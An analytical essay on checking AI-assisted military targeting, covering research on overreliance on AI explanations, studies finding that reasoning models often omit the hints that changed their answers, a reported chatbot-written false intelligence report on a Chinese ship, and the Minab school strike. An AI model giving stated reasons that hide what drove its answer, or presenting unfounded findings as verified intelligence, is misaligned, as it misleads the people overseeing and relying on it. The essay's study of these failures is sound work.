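*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) reports the best-known negative result. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered logic questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and a confidence score, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a written rationale.

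People with AI help did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. This is stronger evidence than earlier studies gave, because the AI was only as accurate as the participants. In the earlier studies the AI was far more accurate, so anything that persuaded people to agree with it would have raised their scores. The result also fits the verifiability argument, since highlighted words show which parts of a beer review influenced the model, but the reader must still read the rest to know whether the writer liked the beer.

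Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found more encouraging results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies with 731 participants, people worked on mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes chose the wrong exit. A highlighted path made people less likely to accept a wrong answer in hard mazes, but it made no clear difference in easy ones, because people could check the answer without it. Explanations that were harder to read helped less. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

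In their interpretation, people weigh the effort of checking against the expected gain. A reviewer's gain depends on the unit. Where superiors want more targets, as B. described, a reviewer may gain nothing by catching a wrong entry, and so might not open even a very convenient link.

Newer studies use language models, whose justifications are closer to what reviewers may now see. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), Si and colleagues asked 80 people to check factual claims. Those who read a model's explanation were faster than those who read search results and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong. Asking the model to argue both for and against the claim reduced this overreliance, but participants still did no better than with search results.

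*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) tested explanations and sources separately with 308 participants. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This is probably the closest published experiment to the two versions of the command post entry, although it used ordinary factual questions and participants' mistakes harmed nobody.

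These failures are unlikely to be isolated. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Explanations made no significant difference to this.

Shereshevsky found that Israeli personnel preferred human sources to software, but that more detail removed this preference. This finding is not necessarily reassuring, because detail may simply make reviewers more likely to accept any entry. In that case, showing them more detail would lead them to approve more bad entries as well as more good ones.

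### Whether a model's stated reasons are accurate

Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. A reviewer can check the reasoning by reading these steps only if they include whatever determined the answer, and the way these models produce text doesn't guarantee that.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct choice was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, including ones where it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

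Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran the best-known test on models trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they asked each multiple-choice question twice, first plainly and then with a hint at an answer. The hint might be a remark that a professor favoured option C, or an answer left in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, very probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using it.

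"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" tested whether models mention a hint in the prompt when it changes their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both rates were lower on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a reviewer couldn't have spotted the omission by looking for short explanations.

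Something similar could easily happen with a target folder. Suppose a note at the top of the file reads, "The colonel thinks this is a command post." Because of the note, the model labels the building a command post, then generates four sentences of explanation about antennas and visitors. A reviewer who checks the explanation will find the antennas and visitors in the records but won't learn that the model would have labeled the building a clinic without the note.

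Both models are now old, and the test may exaggerate the problem, since a model can use such a hint without reasoning through any steps. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested hints that a model could exploit only by working through several steps in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). The written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used them. Written reasoning is therefore more trustworthy for a long calculation, such as fuel and flying time, than for a quick judgment, such as labelling a target "command post".

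By 2026, results for newer models were better but varied widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the hint test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. The rate at which the models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model family predicted this rate better than model size did.

Young also compared the models' working with their final answers. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the working acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. This matters for targeting because a busy reviewer will usually read the paragraph at the top of the folder rather than several pages of working, and the software may not keep the working at all.

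These percentages depend on what counts as an admission. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young applied three counting methods to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning and got 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. So the gap between 25% in 2025 and 89.9% in 2026 reflects differences in both the models and the counting methods. All of these tests used exam-style questions, so they can't establish the rate for a military system with its own instructions and data.

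Even a perfectly accurate explanation would not make the model's reasoning sound. If the model flagged Anton because of his cousin's phone, the reviewer would learn that reason from an accurate explanation, but the phone would still be a poor reason to put him on the list.

### Models that rank targets and draft legal reasons

Very little is publicly known about how militaries use these justifications. Military Times reports that Claude has drafted legal justifications in the Maven Smart System, but the Pentagon has released no examples. Outsiders don't know whether the drafts link to dated records, whether the model writes them before or after it ranks the targets, or whether the lawyer can tell which sentences a model wrote.

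A legal draft is especially hard to check because most of it can be correct while the important part is wrong. Suppose it reads, "The building serves as a command post, so it contributes effectively to military action, and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage." A lawyer can confirm that the conclusion follows if the building is a command post, but that description is only a few words long and comes from the same system that proposed the building as a target.

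A better draft would first give the evidence for its description of the building, with dates and links, and then the strongest argument that the building is something else. The experiment by Si and colleagues suggests that including this argument would make reviewers less credulous, though probably not more accurate than reading the underlying records would.

### The Chinese ship

The most detailed public account of a false AI-written finding reaching US commanders concerns a ship that the military was preparing to board. Although the ship was not on a target list, officers faced a similar problem because they could see the written conclusion but not the evidence for it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They wrote that an intelligence report, circulated that spring during the war with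 Iran, claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

Four unnamed sources told CNN that armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. Shortly before the operation to intercept it, officials looked more closely at the report on the ship and found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had prepared it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off.

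The analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the finished report as formatted like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. The formatting probably did much to mislead them, because a commander who sees a chatbot's answer on a screen may think to ask where it came from.

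People caught the mistake before anyone boarded the ship, as defenders of layered review would expect. But the accounts don't explain what prompted the closer look, so it is hard to tell whether a routine check worked or someone happened to be suspicious. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, citing CNN, reports that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards.

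Much of the story is unconfirmed. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence on the manifest originated, answered CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says the chatbot could have been GenAI.mil, the platform the Pentagon gives its staff, but that this is unclear.

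Retellings of CNN's report differ on who combined public information with secret signals intelligence. Hindustan Times and Ynetnews write that the chatbot did, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst supplied the mixture. If the software chose the evidence, a reviewer would need to know what it had searched, whereas a colleague could have asked the analyst to explain his or her choice. It is also unclear whether the chatbot invented an item of cargo or drew a bad inference from a real one. Reading the manifest would have exposed an invented item within minutes, but it might have taken an engineer to catch a bad inference from, say, a real shipment of industrial pumps.

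Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on CNN, so the number of articles doesn't make it more reliable. Neither does the letter that three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, sent that month to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Gulf News' *Senators demand full access for watchdogs to review AI use* quotes it at length. The senators cite "a public report" of an aborted operation driven by "potential AI-hallucination" and also raise the strike on Minab. They offer no evidence of their own for either case, and Gulf News notes that the material they released doesn't independently establish the failures.

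The senators asked for immediate investigations by the inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, with unrestricted access to both incidents and any others not yet made public. They also wrote that strong standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can guarantee that, just as none can rule out human errors. A rule that every AI-written finding must be labelled and link to the record behind it would be easier to enforce, and would have given the officers who received the report on the ship a record to check.

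On 29 October two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the same near miss in a letter to President Trump. The letter mainly concerned his own use of chatbots and the retention of his prompts and the responses. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the National Archives tells agencies to keep as records any AI results they rely on in making decisions. If the analyst's command kept such records, an inspector general could compare the question about the manifest and the chatbot's answer with the manifest itself.

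## What the Minab school strike shows about checking

US missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, after nobody corrected an outdated description of the building. This happened earlier in the same war as the chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship, which people caught before anyone boarded it. Reporters have reconstructed much of how the school was approved as a target. They rely mostly on unnamed officials, and the Pentagon has not released its inquiry, but their accounts are detailed enough that we can ask what each kind of check would have found.

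### The strike and the death toll

The US and Israeli attack on Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time on Saturday, 28 February 2026. Saturday is a school day in Iran. The provincial governor said the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school came an hour later, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

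A UN fact-finding mission on Iran counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. It found that one munition struck the school's lower floor and a second then struck the upper floor, where children had moved. The mission concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact", according to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), an article on the activist site YAC News that quotes the mission's report. The missiles therefore went where the military aimed them, and the mistake was in identifying the building.

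Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 182. Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in early April, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and a teacher's unborn child, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) gives the same total but lists nine parents and no unborn child. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Middle East Eye's *UN investigates strike on Iranian girls' school* gives at least 175, and Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Straight Arrow News. The 156 figure is probably the best supported, since it comes with a breakdown and Amnesty also uses it, but it depends at least partly on Iranian officials.

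### How the entry reached the strike list

The school building was once part of the Revolutionary Guard's compound, and satellite images from 2013 show the two as one site. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times ran in September, says the work on the walls and entrances seems to have finished by 2017. It describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and was active on social media, according to Air Force Times.

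One US intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a tool that wasn't connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), as a product of the 1980s that still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its record.

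In February 2026 the database therefore still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was a high priority. Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets. The site was then among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but Maven reduced much of the work to several minutes. The command then approved the site, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

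The drop from hours to minutes was in the time taken to compile the list and match targets to the operation's objectives, so we can't infer from it that anyone verified the school's entry in minutes. But the same officials said the order for an overwhelming attack also left less time to finalise targets.

CNN reported in July, according to Straight Arrow News, that the Pentagon's targeting systems had marked some records of Iranian targets as outdated and in need of review. Three unnamed sources said senior commanders approved strikes on some of those targets anyway. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Straight Arrow News says the warnings they disregarded covered the school site, where the intelligence was years out of date. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

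### What each check would have found

A reviewer doing a sanity check would probably have approved the entry within seconds. It described a Revolutionary Guard naval facility, and the Guard did have a naval base next door, so anyone who glanced at the map would have seen military buildings around the right spot. The building was also unlikely to be on the no-strike list, because the main database listed it as military.

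The estimate of civilian harm would not have helped either if it started from the same description, because a planner who believed the building was a naval office would have had no reason to check whether lessons were under way at 10.45 on a Saturday morning.

A source check should have led the reviewer to send the entry back, because the school's record was years out of date. If CNN's sources are right, the system even displayed a warning that the record was old. The check wouldn't have identified the building as a school.

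The age of the data may not be the whole explanation, though. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the fence, the painted walls and the football pitch had been there for at least a year. If the date is right and the image was reasonably sharp, a reviewer who opened it could have seen signs of a school. The military's image may have been less clear than the commercial ones, or "seven years" may be approximate. Staff may also have checked the coordinates against the image without asking what the building was for.

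Independent confirmation would very probably have exposed the mistake, with much less effort than in Anton's case, where the reviewer needed a drone or an informant. In Minab, a new satellite photograph or an internet search might have been enough. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school by searching Iranian business listings.

A reviewer would have needed evidence about the building on the target list itself. A photograph of boats or guards at the base next door could have seemed to confirm the entry, but it would look the same whether the building was a naval office or a school. The play markings could help distinguish the two, because a naval office would be unlikely to have any.

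Suppose, as a guess, that an analyst needs five minutes to compare an entry's description with a recent photograph and search for the site online. Checking 1,000 entries would take about 83 hours, or a little over four hours for each of 20 analysts. If the system had marked 300 of them as outdated, checking only those would take 25 hours. Proper vetting could easily take two hours per entry, or 600 hours for the 300 marked entries. That is a lot for a staff preparing for war, but the United States and Israel chose when to attack, and the building had been a school for years.

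The signs of a school are easier to see in the 2018 image now that we know what the building was. An analyst reviewing 1,000 entries would have seen many old military sites with new walls or repainted buildings, most of them still military, so a rule that stopped every altered site would have produced many false alarms. A football pitch alone would not have shown that the site was a school, because military sites can have them too. The school's website and business listings were stronger evidence because they identified it as a school, but somebody had to think of looking for them.

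Checking the reasoning behind this entry would probably have revealed no error. The step from "Revolutionary Guard naval facility" to "target for the first day" was sound, given the commanders' aim. An analyst could have examined every weight in Maven's ranking and agreed with it, because the error was in the description on which the ranking depended. Lavender had the opposite problem, since the step from phone records to membership was itself doubtful.

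Testing the system as a whole before the war might have been more useful. A tester could have entered a record that nobody had confirmed for ten years and seen what Maven did with it. If Maven had ranked it like any other record, the staff would have known they had to look for stale data themselves.

Of the four checks, the two that test the facts behind the entry would probably have stopped it, while a glance or an audit of the ranking would probably have let it through. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. That is plausible for a reviewer who saw only the entry, but much less so for a commander who saw a warning that the record was old.

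### Who was supposed to notice

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, officials told Bloomberg. They said it was unclear why the staff expected this. A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

Some users relied on the software to check the records, while the company that made it considered checking them the users' job, so each side could believe the records were in order. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract.

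Similarly, the students in Skitka's flight simulation stopped watching the gauges because an automated aid usually warned them of problems. The reliance at Minab may have been less justified, since nobody has shown that Maven ever gave reliable warnings about old data. A user who sees no warning can't tell whether the software checked for a problem and found none, or never checked. A line on the screen such as "age of data not checked" would have made the difference clear.

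This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If staff relied on Maven to flag old records and it didn't, the reviewers lacked information. If commanders saw warnings and went ahead, they had the information and decided that speed mattered more. Both accounts could be true, because the databases may have carried warnings that Maven's users did not see, or junior staff may have relied on the software while their superiors overrode the warnings. If reviewers lacked information, the military would need to show them the age of each record on screen. If commanders overrode warnings, it would need a rule that an outdated record can't go forward until somebody has checked it, because a commander can dismiss a warning.

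The military already had a procedure for such questions, called vetting, but it is optional under current US doctrine, according to The Decoder. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the attack, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that he could hardly find people for the work as early as 2017. If he is right, the command may have come to rely on the software partly because it had too few people who could do the checking well.

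### The missing civilian-harm review

After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the Pentagon built up teams whose job was to look for civilians and reduce harm to them. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, says the 2022 strategy for reducing civilian harm called for deeper planning before attacks, such as mapping where civilians were in real time. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025.

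Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that about 200 people once worked on this mission and that the administration cut roughly 90% of them. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign. Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. They blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine in recent years, although no rule required them.

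At an hour per target, ten people would have needed ten 10-hour days to review 1,000 targets, and one person would have needed 100 such days. The remaining adviser could have reviewed only a small part of the list, even with a seat in the planning room.

Current and former officials told Allam that the full programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed across many operations over the past year. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg about this strike did not know whether a review would have raised questions about the school. That probably depends on how the team mapped civilians. It would have had a good chance of noticing a school with 403 pupils if it had looked at recent photographs to see who used each building near the base, but it would have made the same mistake if it had used population data for the town and taken the building's label from the main database.

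These teams could add something that another reviewer of the same file could not, because an intelligence analyst asks where the enemy is and a civilian-harm adviser asks who else is there. Reviewers who ask different questions are less likely to miss the same thing, even when they use some of the same images.

### The function Palantir added afterwards

Palantir has since changed Maven. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that new functions "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target" and flag errors that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies. No outside test of them is public.

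By that description, the software performs an automated source check. If it examines only the old database, it could flag a record that nobody has confirmed for years, which would have been enough to hold back the entry for the school. It could not detect that the building was a school, because the database didn't contain that fact. Neither software nor a person can independently check a record by looking only at the same record again.

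The function would come closer to independent confirmation if it could search the tool that held the analyst's 2019 note. The analyst had noticed changes at the site itself, and the note contradicted the record. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main one, so linking them might help more than improving the software that reads them.

Some targeting experts propose automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps. In Minab, this would have provided an outside check if the map showed the school. A "primary school" label is a strong reason to stop and look, but a blank space on the map is very weak evidence of a naval base, since maps leave out many schools, especially in poorer countries. Labels can also be wrong, and an enemy could add a false one to protect a real base. The experts therefore propose flagging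 anomalies for a human to review rather than relying on the map alone to decide.

Even a good version of the function would have two drawbacks. Like any merging of feeds, it would leave reviewers with fewer sources that Maven hasn't already used. Staff would also have more reason to expect Maven to find stale data, so they might check less carefully themselves and let through more of the mistakes it misses.

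The report that the new function has "caught some anomalies" doesn't show how many it missed. The military could first test it on the school's entry as it stood on 27 February, but passing would prove little because the developers presumably had that entry in mind. A more informative test would use errors they had never seen, such as outdated records of former barracks that are now clinics, mosques or blocks of flats.

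### Whether AI was to blame

Early coverage often blamed the chatbot Claude. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that, contrary to the early coverage, such a chatbot apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Later accounts partly answer that question, but they rely only on unnamed officials.

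| Reading | Who gives it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human error and not AI | Albergotti's sources, March | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign |
| Overreliance on AI as one of several causes | Officials cited by Bloomberg, September | Direct involvement in the Pentagon inquiry |
| No evidence that Maven was at fault | Palantir | The company's own statement |
| No decisive role for a chatbot | heise online | Analyses available at the time |
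| Failure to do everything feasible to verify | UN mission, September | Interviews, satellite images, videos, analysis of munitions |

Albergotti's sources and Bloomberg's disagree less than the first two rows suggest, and both could be right. Albergotti's sources were talking about the original mistake, which people made when they failed to update a record. No published account says that software invented the classification. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg were talking about a later stage, when staff put the record into Maven and some of them trusted Maven to catch problems.

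The March account probably understates Maven's part. The site came from records that humans had built up over years, as Albergotti's sources thought, but according to Bloomberg it also went through Maven, which recommended it. Klare (2026) also reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets. They were describing the campaign as a whole, so their statement doesn't show what Maven did with this entry.

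The Bloomberg sources are the best placed of those who have spoken, since they worked on the inquiry. But they are unnamed, and they said they could share only part of what they knew. Readers also can't see how the inquiry weighed the causes it identified. "Overreliance on AI" could mean that a few people misunderstood one feature, or that the whole command had stopped checking.

Palantir denied only that it was at fault, but preventing another strike like this one requires knowing what the screen displayed. Software can do everything its contract requires and still make a mistake easier to overlook, for example by presenting a record from 2013 in the same clean format as one from last week. Whether Maven did this is not public.

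The strike could easily have happened without AI. The record would still have been wrong, and in Belgrade, where AI played no part, the CIA picked the wrong building and outdated databases failed to reveal the mistake. A slower staff might have noticed the problem, or might have listed fewer sites for the first day and left this one out. It might also have worked from the same record for three weeks and been just as wrong. The public evidence can't settle this, because it concerns a single entry that is known only because it led to a disaster. Nobody has published the error rate among that day's other targets or the number of wrong entries that reviewers caught.

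### The UN mission's finding

In its report, published on 17 September, the UN mission did not need to decide what part AI had played. According to Bloomberg, it concluded that the United States had breached its duty to do "everything feasible to verify" the target before attacking. The United States could hardly argue that getting a recent photograph of a fixed building was not feasible, since it had years of satellite images and had chosen the day of its attack.

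The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. According to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, it considered the failure to update the databases and confirm the target more than negligence. It found that the United States had acted recklessly and been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The investigators described the school as clearly identifiable and found no evidence of military use.

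The claim about awareness is the most open to dispute. An analyst noted in 2019 that the site had changed, but a commander who approved the entry seven years later may never have heard of the note. If a state counts as aware of anything its analysts have written down, the finding is easy to support. If someone who took part in the decision must have been aware, much depends on CNN's report. A commander who saw that the record was outdated, knew it might be wrong and went ahead to save time would fit the description of recklessness quite well, and much better than one whose screen displayed no warning. Even if there was no warning, the staff who built the process might still have failed in their duty to verify.

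The mission is an investigative body, not a court, although prosecutors may use its findings. The Pentagon declined to comment on the findings and said its own investigation was continuing. A White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

### The unreleased inquiry

By early March, a preliminary inquiry had pointed to the United States. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting confirmed this and attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), citing the New York Times, added that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The full investigation began that month. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, linked the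 damage to a US attack in testimony to the House, but the government has not formally accepted responsibility.

Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, unnamed sources said advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold it back at least until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing. On 27 November, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still not published its conclusions. By then, relatives of the dead had begun a civil case in Tehran to claim compensation from the United States.

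The report could answer several questions that the leaks leave open. It could confirm or refute the claim that the school's own record carried a warning, and state who saw it and whether anybody requested vetting. It could also show what Maven displayed to the people who approved the site and how long they spent on it. A short public summary that blamed "outdated intelligence" would answer none of these questions, because the outdated intelligence has been known about since March.

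In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also calls for its release. Negotiators were still working on the bill on 2 December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. The House deadline is weak because the 30 days begin only when the Pentagon declares the investigation complete.
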